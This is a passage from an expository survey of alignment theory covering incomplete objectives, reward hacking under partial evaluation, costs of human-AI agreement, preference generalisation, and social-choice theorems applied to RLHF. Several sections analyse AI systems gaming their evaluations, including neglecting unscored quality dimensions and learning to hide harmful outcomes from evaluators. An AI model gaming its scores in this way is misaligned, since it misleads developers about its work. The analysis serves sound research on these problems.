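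Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition about pushing too far. Without them, an incomplete objective can be harmless. For example, if moving a pound from a home's garden to its meals always gains twice as much utility as it loses, a manager told to think only of meals will keep making things better. Most things people care about have diminishing returns, so the theorem probably describes the usual case. How bad the result gets then depends on how low the missing attribute can go. The loss is limited if the manager neglects the garden, which can only disappear, but residents' suffering can become much worse than it is now.

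The paper also offers a solution. The person can name a few attributes, let the system improve them for a short time, and then name others. If the system can hold everything else fixed, naming two attributes at a time is enough to reach the best possible state, given diminishing returns, and nobody has to write down the complete objective. But the person has to see the whole state each time, including the attributes she hasn't named, and know which of them matters most at that point. The method would help designers who left out diversity to save effort, but not the daughter, who never learns about the sedation.

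Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion with a model from the economics of employment. In the model, a system divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, and evaluators score only some of them. The system works partly to raise its scores and partly to achieve what its developers want, to the extent that training has given it those goals. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little effort into the unscored dimensions.

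That result does not measure how much harm follows. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluation scores only one, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation has half of the influence on the system, the system puts 80% of its effort into the scored dimension instead of 50%, but total quality is only 5% below the best possible. If the evaluation has 90% of the influence, the loss is about 23%. An inevitable distortion can therefore cause only a small loss if the system has learned most of what its developers want.

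Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 5 tools give 15 dimensions of quality and 50 tools give 1,275. Developers who can run three checks per tool would cover everything with 5 tools but only 12% with 50. Their prediction assumes that a fixed share of the pairs interact in ways that matter. They also dismiss using one overall score, arguing that a single number controls only one dimension. That seems mistaken, because the developers' true objective in the model is itself a single number that depends on every dimension, and a system that maximised it would do exactly what the developers want. The usefulness of an overall score depends on whether the evaluator can perceive all the dimensions.

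### The cost of reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models human-AI alignment as a conversation in which N parties, some human and some AI, discuss M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The parties start with different information and perhaps different priors, and exchange messages until their expected scores on every objective differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ.

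In the worst case, any method of reaching agreement requires at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it. The paper also gives a procedure that always succeeds, after a number of messages of order

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²).

The term containing D comes from building a shared prior. If two parties begin with the same prior, they disagree only because they have seen different things. Each estimate one announces gives the other some of the missing information, and the time they need depends on how closely they must agree. If their priors differ, the disagreement could come from any of the D states, and the procedure may have to work through all of them. With two parties, one objective, and ε and δ both at 0.1, the term containing D is about 4.2 million for a world with 20 yes-or-no features,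 and the other term is about 1.3 million, ignoring constants. With 40 features, the term containing D rises to 4.4 trillion and the other doesn't change.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound for a large class of procedures that build a shared prior in this way and in which no single message changes anyone's beliefs too abruptly. The bound is of order M N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors are at the start. If the priors are identical, ν is 0 and the bound doesn't depend on D.

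The paper concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should look for a small set of values on which people can agree. The theorems support this less directly than they appear to. All parties in the model score any given state identically and disagree only about how likely the states are, so the term containing D measures how much communication it takes to agree on facts. The minimum number of bits grows in proportion to M, so a thousand objectives require at least a thousand times the minimum for one, which computers could easily handle. The paper's own procedure could need up to a billion times as many messages for a thousand objectives as for one, because its second term grows with the cube of M, but the paper doesn't prove that this many are necessary. The minimum becomes unmanageable if there are about as many separate objectives as states, which would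 happen only if people's values had almost no structure.

Limits on computing power add to the difficulty. Nayebi calculates that two parties with a shared prior, one objective and very loose tolerances might need a number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long if their conversation has to look like one between perfect reasoners. This is an upper bound for one procedure, and faster ones may exist.

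A separate theorem concerns rare states in the procedures Nayebi studies, where parties with limited computing power learn each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If their beliefs differ only about a very rare state, the number of samples they need is inversely proportional to the size of the difference. For example, if an AI system causes a disaster in one situation out of a million, a thousand random tests have a 0.1% chance of including such a situation, and about three million tests are needed for a 95% chance. In the theorem's most extreme case, the number of samples grows exponentially with D.

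Nayebi takes this to show that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", because training will miss rare states where the loss is high. But a state that rare adds almost nothing to the expected value of a score between 0 and 1, unless the system makes it more common than it was in the samples, as when a system learns to keep mass graves out of the pictures. Optimisation can do this, so the worry is reasonable, but it depends on the further assumption that optimisation will make these states more common. An engineer who suspects a particular failure can also describe it or build a test for it, without having to find it by sampling. This fits Nayebi's own advice to concentrate on the states that matter most for safety instead of covering all states evenly.

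### Whether a few answers can generalise

The daughter needs millions of comparisons to rank the homes only if we can't assume that her values follow any pattern. But real values seem to follow patterns. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a system can infer some of a person's values from others, because people reason from what they want to what would bring it about. Someone who wants her children to be healthy will want lead paint removed once she learns that it would harm them. A system could infer this without observing any of her choices about paint.

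Inferences like this could apply to distant outcomes, including ones that nobody will live to see. They work best for things she values as means to an end. They don't show how she would weigh her children's health against their freedom, and a system that is wrong about her ends will also infer the wrong means.

Researchers have tested the more modest idea that most people's tastes in chatbot answers are mixtures of a few common ones. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, first learn a handful of basic scoring functions from many people's comparisons. The system then asks a new user about ten questions, chosen to reveal how much weight she gives each function. In a test, real users preferred the resulting answers to those of an unmodified GPT-4o 67% of the time. *LoRe* (2025), by Bose and colleagues, makes a similar assumption.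 *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports adapting a reward model to a new person with a few dozen comparisons.

A system can beat an unmodified chatbot without having learned anything about the individual, since its answers might be ones that most people like. To separate these possibilities, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's score into a part common to everyone and a personal part. They fitted this model to two large collections of real comparisons. In one of them, the common part raised accuracy on new comparisons from 64% to 67%. Removing the personal part made no measurable difference in either collection. For new users, learning the personal part from five answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and learning it from fifty didn't improve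 accuracy. They also report that a bug affected the higher accuracies published for *LoRe*.

They checked that their method could detect personal tastes by testing it on artificial data with conflicting tastes built in. There, a user's own fitted preferences predicted her choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's did. So the real data probably contain little personal variation of the kind this method can detect, though it could have missed subtler differences.

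This result is discouraging for personalisation but fairly encouraging for generalisation. Preferences learned from 140 people improved predictions for 60 others by about as much as for the original 140, even though the model had no answers from the 60. The model still got a third of the comparisons wrong. Some of those errors may come from noise in people's answers, and others may come from values that no common score captures.

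An assistant can also generalise wrongly from a person's answers. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain things, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant might conclude that she wants family doctors and steer her away from a specialist who explains things well. In the experiment, language models saw a user's past choices, in which a moral value always appeared together with a superficial feature such as formal language. The models then had to predict the user's choice when one option had the value and the other had the feature.

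Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, when guessing at random would give 50%. Forty examples worked no better than five, which makes sense because all forty fitted both explanations equally well. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. They did well when told which value each option represented, so their difficulty seems to have been recognising the value behind the choices.

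The test is deliberately harsher than real life, where values and superficial features rarely go together perfectly. None of the models is newer than April 2025, and current ones may do better. But more capable models can't remove the ambiguity in the examples. They can only use what they learned from human writing to better guess which explanation is more plausible.

Pretrained models contain some structure of this sort. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on others. Training on one value often shifted adherence to values absent from the training data. The models also organised values in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their patterns of similarity. This suggests that they had learned something common to human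 writing rather than quirks of one network.

Developers can't yet rely on this structure, because they can't predict it well. Comparing written descriptions of the values hardly predicted the side effects (a correlation of 0.05), while comparing the models' internal activity predicted them better (0.45). The paper also cites research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A few examples may therefore change much of a model's behaviour, but not in the way that the people who supplied them would want.

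The people in these datasets ranked text they could read. To predict how the town's voters would rank leaks in the year 5000, a system would have to know how much their concern fades with time. If every comparison concerned harms within the next ten years, the date would barely vary, and the answers could leave its weight undetermined, as with the cost of the nursing homes. A pretrained model would guess the weight. The guess might be good, but if time is just one more feature with its own weight, asking the voters about it would take only a few more questions.

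## Theorems on combining rankings when people disagree about the facts

Two of the town's voters may fear a leak in the year 5000 equally but vote differently on the waste store because one thinks the containers will hold and the other doesn't. Each vote reflects both values and beliefs, as a single ranker's judgment of an empty log did, so combining the votes combines both.

The town could wait for evidence to bring the voters' beliefs together. Older theorems imply that enough evidence will do this if everyone knows how likely each observation would be under each possible state of the facts. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, showed that even a tiny uncertainty about how observations relate to the facts can leave people's beliefs far apart after infinitely many observations. Suppose a sensor in the store reports no damage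 a thousand times. A voter who trusts the sensor will feel reassured, but one who suspects it is stuck would have expected those readings whether or not there was damage.

### When everyone agrees on the probabilities

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered people who disagree only about values. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

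Suppose a council can build a clinic that gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, a library that gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, or a park that gives each of them ½. A coin toss between the clinic and the library also gives each of them an expected ½, so both are indifferent between the toss and the park, and society must be too. Because society maximises expected utility, it values the toss halfway between the clinic and the library, so it must value the park there too. Applying the same reasoning to other mixtures produces the weighted sum. Society therefore can't place extra value on the park for treating Ann and Bob equally, which some people will see as a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

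According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but others have since proved the theorem in several ways. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves the combined ranking unchanged, so the weights mean little until somebody chooses a common scale. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) adopts one convention, which is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

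### Agreement for opposite reasons

Now suppose Ann and Bob also disagree about the facts. They are considering a plan whose result depends on a hidden fact, and both value the status quo at 0.

| | Value if the fact holds | Value if it doesn't | Probability that it holds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −10 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8 |
| Bob | −10 | +10 | 0.1 | −0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = +8 |

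Both prefer the plan. But if they shared any belief *p* about the fact, Ann would expect 20*p* − 10 and Bob would expect 10 − 20*p*, which add up to zero, so the plan can help one of them only if it harms the other. A reward model trained on their comparisons would still be fitted to two votes for the plan and none against.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group hopes the bridge will end the old way of life, and the other is sure it won't. Mongin argues that an outside organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as grounds for funding the bridge, because a decision on people's behalf should rest on their reasons, and here the reasons conflict. He also shows that such cases are common. In the standard model of choice under uncertainty, if two people's beliefs differ at all and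 they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree for opposite reasons about infinitely many choices.

When people agree on a choice only because their beliefs differ, acting on that agreement can leave them worse off in total. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen planning a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and calling it off at 0. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he expects at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel and wants to fight. But whoever wins, their utilities will add up to −4, compared with 0 if they call it off.

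### The impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, then maximises expected utility. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option if everyone would prefer another. They proved that the group can meet these requirements only if its rule for beliefs is dictatorial, meaning that it always adopts the same member's beliefs.

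*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1993) drops the requirement that the group handle beliefs and values separately, but the problem remains. If the group must follow its members whenever they all strictly prefer one option, then, under some technical assumptions, it must copy one member's beliefs or one member's utilities. If it must also follow members who have a strict preference when everyone else is indifferent, no rule works unless the members already share their beliefs or their utilities.

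To see why, suppose a scheme affects only Ann, who gains 1 if the fact holds and loses 4 if it doesn't. She thinks the fact is 90% likely, so she expects to gain 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Bob is indifferent, so society must approve. If society gives Ann any weight, it can approve only if it thinks the fact is more than 80% likely. But a mirror-image scheme that affects only Bob requires society to think the fact is less than 20% likely, so society can't approve both schemes.

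Allowing people to be vague about probabilities helps only a little. Eric Danan and colleagues studied people who hold a range of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it is better across the whole range. Society can then give everyone some weight only if the ranges overlap. If Ann's range is 0.6 to 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1 to 0.5, society has to ignore one of them. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) extends this to people who find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. Overlapping ranges are then not enough, because everyone must share a most plausible probability. If Ann's is 0.50 and Bob's is 0.51, society still has to ignore one of them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura 2025) shows that a related unanimity principle fails even when everyone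 has the same range.

These results are less serious than they sound, because they require society to respect unanimity in every conceivable choice. Suppose Ann and Bob assign an event precise probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, and society uses 0.505. Society will then overrule a preference they share only when the choice depends on that small difference. The conflict is serious when people's beliefs are far apart, and they are most likely to stay far apart on questions that nobody can check.

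### Ignoring some kinds of agreement

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's remedy is to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the results. For example, if Ann and Bob are both indifferent between two bets on a fair coin, society must be indifferent too, but it doesn't have to follow their agreement about the plan. This weaker condition still implies that society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. It also implies that society's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs, though ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. If Ann and Bob have equal weights, society thinks the fact 50% likely and values the plan at 0. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) derives the same kind of average from a different condition.

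Averaging people's probabilities can discard what they know. In a version of Mongin's example, an urn contains one white ball for every nine black ones. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each is then asked how likely it is that the two draws included an even number of white balls. Both answer 10%, so the average is 10%. But someone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 90%, so both must have drawn white, and the true probability is 100%. Ann and Bob would work this out themselves if they heard each other's answers, which is a good reason to let people talk before combining their beliefs.

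Averaging probabilities also gives different results depending on whether the group averages before or after learning new evidence. Suppose the evidence is three times as likely if the fact holds as if it doesn't. Ann's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.96 and Bob's from 0.1 to 0.25, for an average of 0.61. If the group averages first and then learns, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Dietrich (2021) proved in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group which learns consistently has to combine beliefs geometrically while still adding up values. Ann's odds are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 9, so their geometric mean is even odds. After the evidence, their odds are 27 to 1 and 1 to 3, with a geometric mean of 3 to 1. That is a probability of 0.75, the same as if the group had combined their beliefs before learning. The drawback is that if Bob puts the probability at exactly zero, the group must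 do so too, and no evidence can change it.

### The no-betting test

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) endorse a change if everyone it affects prefers it, and if they would all still prefer it under at least one hypothetical shared belief. In one example, a computer scientist is 90% sure that her start-up would make $10 million but won't risk $1 million of her own. An investor thinks success is only 30% likely, but provides the money in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on 30%. Ann and Bob's plan fails because Ann would need a probability above one half and Bob would need one below it.

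A regulator can apply the second part of the test without knowing what anyone believes, which is useful because people can hide or misstate their beliefs. But the test only rules out some agreements and doesn't rank the options that people disagree about.

The test's result also depends on which possibilities are listed. Suppose somebody adds a third possibility, in which the plan is worth +10 to each of Ann and Bob, though both consider it impossible. If they thought all three possibilities equally likely, each would expect about 3.3, so the plan now passes. The paper acknowledges this problem. An alternative test by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoids it by using only mixtures of the beliefs that people actually hold, but this excludes the truth if everyone is wrong in the same direction. Experience helps to decide which possible oil prices to take seriously, but when nobody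 can check a fact, a plan's supporters can keep adding possibilities that favour it.

### Letting the evidence settle the bet

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give up the fixed weights rather than restrict unanimity. In their example, two people own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. One is 90% sure the cake is red, and the other is 90% sure it is green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

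Critch and Russell prove that a system which never passes up such an improvement must judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and must shift weight towards whoever predicts its observations better. If the owners start with equal weights, observing a red cake changes the weights to 9 to 1.

This seems fair for two owners who know each other's beliefs and agree to the bet, even though their utilities will add up to 30 instead of the 40 from splitting the cake. It suits the town less well, because the people living there in the year 5000 won't have agreed to it. If no observation bears on the hidden fact, the weights never change. The system would carry out Ann and Bob's plan because each expects +8, even though one of them would lose 10 and nobody would find out which one.

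### Asking about values and beliefs separately

The town could ask its voters how bad a leak would be and ask geologists how likely one is. If the voters' combined answers make a leak 200 times as bad as the store's benefits are good, the town should accept the store if the chance of a leak is below 1 in 200. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, defend separating the two questions. They regard combining values as an ethical problem and combining beliefs as a problem about knowledge, and see no reason why one theorem should solve both. They show that if society respects unanimous preferences about gambles on events to which everyone gives almost the same probability, it must add up people's values, but its beliefs are unrestricted. One such event is a late decimal digit of some measurement being a 7.

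If beliefs and values are averaged separately, society will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Billot and Qu, 2021) shows that this method amounts to respecting only agreements that still hold under beliefs society finds reasonable. A society that thought each duellist had an even chance would value the duel at −2 for each of them and refuse to endorse it. That seems right for the duel, but the people of a town might object if a calculation overrode their unanimous vote.

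Separating beliefs from values works best when people can say how good each outcome would be with all the relevant facts settled. Choices alone don't reveal this if an outcome's value may depend on which facts hold, because different combinations of beliefs and values can then explain the same choices. Direct questions can also fail if they ask about means, such as yearly inspections, instead of what people ultimately care about.

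Someone also has to judge the beliefs, and a scoring rule can't be applied to a forecast about the year 5000 in time to help. Suppose the town averages its voters' estimates. If 99 voters put the chance of a leak at 0.1% and one opponent of the store claims 50%, the average is about 0.6%, which is enough for the town to reject the store. The opponent would barely change a geometric average, but one supporter who claimed 0% would bring it to zero.

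The town could give more weight to geologists who had correctly predicted how much the containers would corrode in ten years. This would at least expose the worst forecasters. But voters may disagree about how well ten years of corrosion predicts the next three thousand, and then only some of them will be persuaded by the geologists' track record.

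## Theorems on combining comparisons from people with different values

Even if geologists could settle every question about the containers, so that all the town's voters knew what each option would lead to, the voters could still disagree because they want different things. One voter likes deep burial best, then a surface store, then refusing the waste. A second prefers the surface store, then refusal, then burial. A third prefers refusal, then burial, then the surface store. The town would vote two to one for burial over the surface store, for the surface store over refusal, and for refusal over burial. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's preferences are transitive.

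In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. He required that a rule rank X above Y whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of X and Y depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, which copy one person's strict preferences whatever the others want. The theorem doesn't apply to Harsanyi's weighted sum because that sum uses utilities on a common scale, which rankings don't contain.

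### What one reward model does with everyone's answers

RLHF usually gives up Arrow's second condition. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys a result that dates in part to the 1920s. If a reward model can give each option any score and learns from unlimited comparisons by people with different values, it ranks the options by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against an opponent drawn at random. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century.

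The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's predicted share of wins equals its real share. If the model predicted fewer wins for an option than it really gets, raising the option's score would reduce the fitting penalty, so the fit could still improve. The predicted share rises with the score, and all the options are compared against the same opponents, so an option with a higher score must also have a higher real share.

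Suppose 60 people in 100 rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.6. B beats C every time and A 40% of the time, which averages to 0.7. C scores 0.2. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Without C, A would have come first, so the ranking of A and B depends on the presence of an option that has no chance of winning.

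B is still a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. Critics of Borda's rule complain that it favours bland options because few people rank them last. The rule also rewards lying. If A's 60 supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would drop to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, warn that people who supply comparisons for RLHF have the same incentive to lie. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which amounts to ranking options by how many majority contests they win. This would put A first but ignore the size of each majority.

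### What comparisons say about strength of feeling

Suppose 60% of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If each person picks the option they value more, A wins 60 to 40. But A's average value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, while B's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. The comparisons record which option each person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college, where most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Training on the users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms the few who need the information.

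People's inconsistency helps here because it reveals how strongly they prefer one option to the other. Suppose each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model in which the difference in scores is β times the difference in utility, with utilities between 0 and 1. A higher β means people more reliably pick the option they value more. Someone in the 60% values A only 0.1 more than B, so with β = 10 they pick A 73% of the time. Someone in the 40% almost never picks A, so A's share of the comparisons drops to 44% and B wins. As β rises, choices reveal less about the strength of people's preferences, and once β is above about 16, the majority picks A consistently enough for A to win again.

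Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this can lose. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

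No rule can avoid some distortion if each person answers only one question. Suppose β = 10, and one person in 21 values A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 20 value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first person always picks A, and the other 20 pick it slightly less than half the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons, as does every other option. The answers therefore don't show which option is A, even though its average utility is 1/21, five times that of any other option. A rule can do no better than choose at random, and with many options it will usually choose one other than A.

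The factor of five comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. For people who are nearly indifferent, an extra 0.01 of utility raises the chance of choosing an option by 2.5 percentage points. The enthusiast's full unit of utility raises it by 50 points, or half a point per 0.01. So mild preferences can count five times as much per unit of utility as strong ones. For large β, the ratio is close to β/2.

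| Method | Distortion if training can change the model freely | Distortion if the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Standard RLHF | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

With β = 10, the second column gives a distortion of about 5 for Nash learning and between about 10 and 25 for standard RLHF. The third column matters more in practice, because developers limit how far RLHF can move a model from its starting point.

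An example based on their proof shows how standard RLHF can go so wrong. With β = 10, suppose nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one person in 5,000 values only B, at 1. Raters mostly compare A and B with C, and both almost always lose. B wins slightly more often because of the few people who value it, so the reward model scores B above A. This does harm if the language model can't learn to write C, because it almost never wrote C before training and has to stay close to where it started. Training can then only shift it between A and B, and shifts it towards B, whose average utility is about a five-hundredth of A's. Direct comparisons of A and B would have favoured A by about 73 to 27, but there were too few of them to change the scores.

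### Choosing by lottery

Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a majority of comparisons, instead of giving each option a score. Such a policy can be found by training a model against versions of itself. When people choose among a fixed list of options, the result is a maximal lottery, which assigns each option a probability so that an option drawn at random at least ties, on average, with any other option. If one option beats all the others by majority, it gets a probability of 1. In the town's circle of preferences, burial, the surface store and refusal each get one third.

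The good bound for Nash learning follows from this definition. The learned policy at least ties with every available policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Mild preferences count at most about β/2 times as much per unit of utility as strong ones, so the learned policy's average utility can be lower than the highest by at most that factor. This argument holds however the developers picked the pairs for comparison, so rare comparisons between A and B don't weaken the bound.

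A lottery suits a chatbot, which can vary its answers across millions of similar questions. It suits the town less well, since most voters would be unhappy to see a decision about nuclear waste made at random. The guarantee also covers only the worst case, and it assumes that people waver because they care little about the difference between the options. But a voter who can't picture a leak in the year 5000 may waver between two options that she would care about intensely if she understood them. Her wavering then looks like indifference, and no formula that estimates strength of feeling from inconsistency can correct for this.

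### Near-copies of an option

So far the list of options has been fixed. But a chatbot's possible answers are practically endless, and raters see only a few of them. Suppose raters compare three descriptions of Paris. They prefer the romantic one to the one about art 60% of the time and to the one about food 65% of the time. They prefer art to food 80% of the time. The Borda scores are 0.625 for romance, 0.6 for art and 0.275 for food. Now someone adds a second description of the food with a few words changed. Raters prefer art to each food description 80% of the time, so its score rises to 0.67, while romance gets 0.63. Art now ranks first, although the raters' preferences have not changed.

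Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard RLHF has this weakness. In a small experiment, they used one language model both to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies of some descriptions, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art. The experiment shows that the problem can happen, but the raters were simulated, and they note that real answers to such a question may be more balanced.

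Their remedy gives more unusual answers more weight. They represent each answer as a point in a space of features and weight it by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. If the two food descriptions split one description's weight between them, the scores return to what they were and romance leads again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights, adding a close enough copy of an answer barely changes the learned rewards. The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly and that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair.

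Somebody still has to decide which answers count as similar. Two descriptions of the waste store might differ only by the word "not" and be close together in the feature space, yet mean opposite things. When nobody has seen the outcomes, a developer may have only the similarity of their descriptions to judge by. Maximal lotteries avoid the problem for exact copies, because splitting an option in two only splits its probability. But according to Halpern and colleagues, a copy that is very close but not exact can change the lottery.

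### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers X to Y, Borda's rule always ranks X above Y, because X does at least as well as Y against every other option and beats Y directly. But a real reward model has to compute scores from an answer's features, rather than give each answer its own score, so that it can score answers nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model which adds up weighted features can rank Y above X even when everyone prefers X.

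Suppose answers have two features, detail and warmth, and two thirds of the raters value them equally. The other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth. They all compare three answers:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the two thirds | Value to the one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups rank the answers in opposite orders, so every comparison splits two to one. In the best fit, the reward gap between the first and second answers equals the gap between the second and third. The answers have 2, 1 and 0 units of detail, so detail alone produces equal gaps. Any weight on warmth would make the gaps unequal, so the reward model gives warmth a weight of zero and detail a weight of about 0.47.

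Suppose a new answer has one unit less detail than the third answer and two units more warmth. Both groups prefer the new answer by one unit each, but the reward model scores it 0.47 lower. Nobody had compared the two answers in this version, so missing data could explain the error. Ge and colleagues rule that out by adding an almost identical copy of each answer. Everyone then compares a pair on which they all agree, and the reward model still ranks that pair in the wrong order. The pair is so similar that ranking it correctly hardly improves the overall fit, whereas the disputed comparisons involve large differences and largely determine the weights.

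Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that more flexible reward models can also violate unanimity, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. Each proof fixes the model's size and then constructs a set of answers on which it fails, so the proofs don't show how often large models fail on ordinary data. Thousands of raters also rarely all agree. But Hollender and Kraiczy point out that some developers judge answers by a few written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness. If each principle counts as a voter, unanimous verdicts are common, and an answer that is better on every principle could still get a lower reward.

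They also find a condition that restores unanimity for models that add up weighted features. The comparisons must cover every direction of difference equally, and every difference must have the same length. In the example, raters would have to compare answers that differ only in warmth as often as answers that differ only in detail. Developers can rescale the differences to the same length, but they can cover every direction equally only if they know the features and can produce answers that vary in all of them. Even when the condition holds, the model may contradict a majority.

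Other remedies change the fitting rule. Ge and colleagues fill the ranking from the top, trying first the answers that win the most majority contests. They accept an answer only if some set of feature weights can produce the ranking so far and still respect every unanimous preference. This requires each rater's own ranking to fit the features. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that requirement by allowing each answer a small correction to its score. They compute the smallest total correction that satisfies all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. New answers have no corrections, so the model must score them using its weights alone. On real data, the version designed for this violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than standard fitting.

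### Asking each person for more

If each person answers only once, a group in which 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B can't be distinguished from one in which everyone wavers and picks A six times in ten. Asking each person twice separates the two cases. In the first group, 60% answer A twice and 40% answer B twice. In the second, if the answers are independent, 36% answer A twice, 16% answer B twice and 48% give one of each.

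Halpern and colleagues report two results that generalise this. If people's values are weighted sums of features, then under mild conditions two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each set of values. In another model, one question per person is enough if it asks for the best of three options. A developer who knows how values are distributed can consider more than the average utility of an answer, for example by multiplying people's utilities. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second.

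Extra answers from each person help only if the rule uses the fact that they came from the same person. Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst case stays at least as bad as β/2 no matter how many questions each person answers. The same is true of Nash learning.

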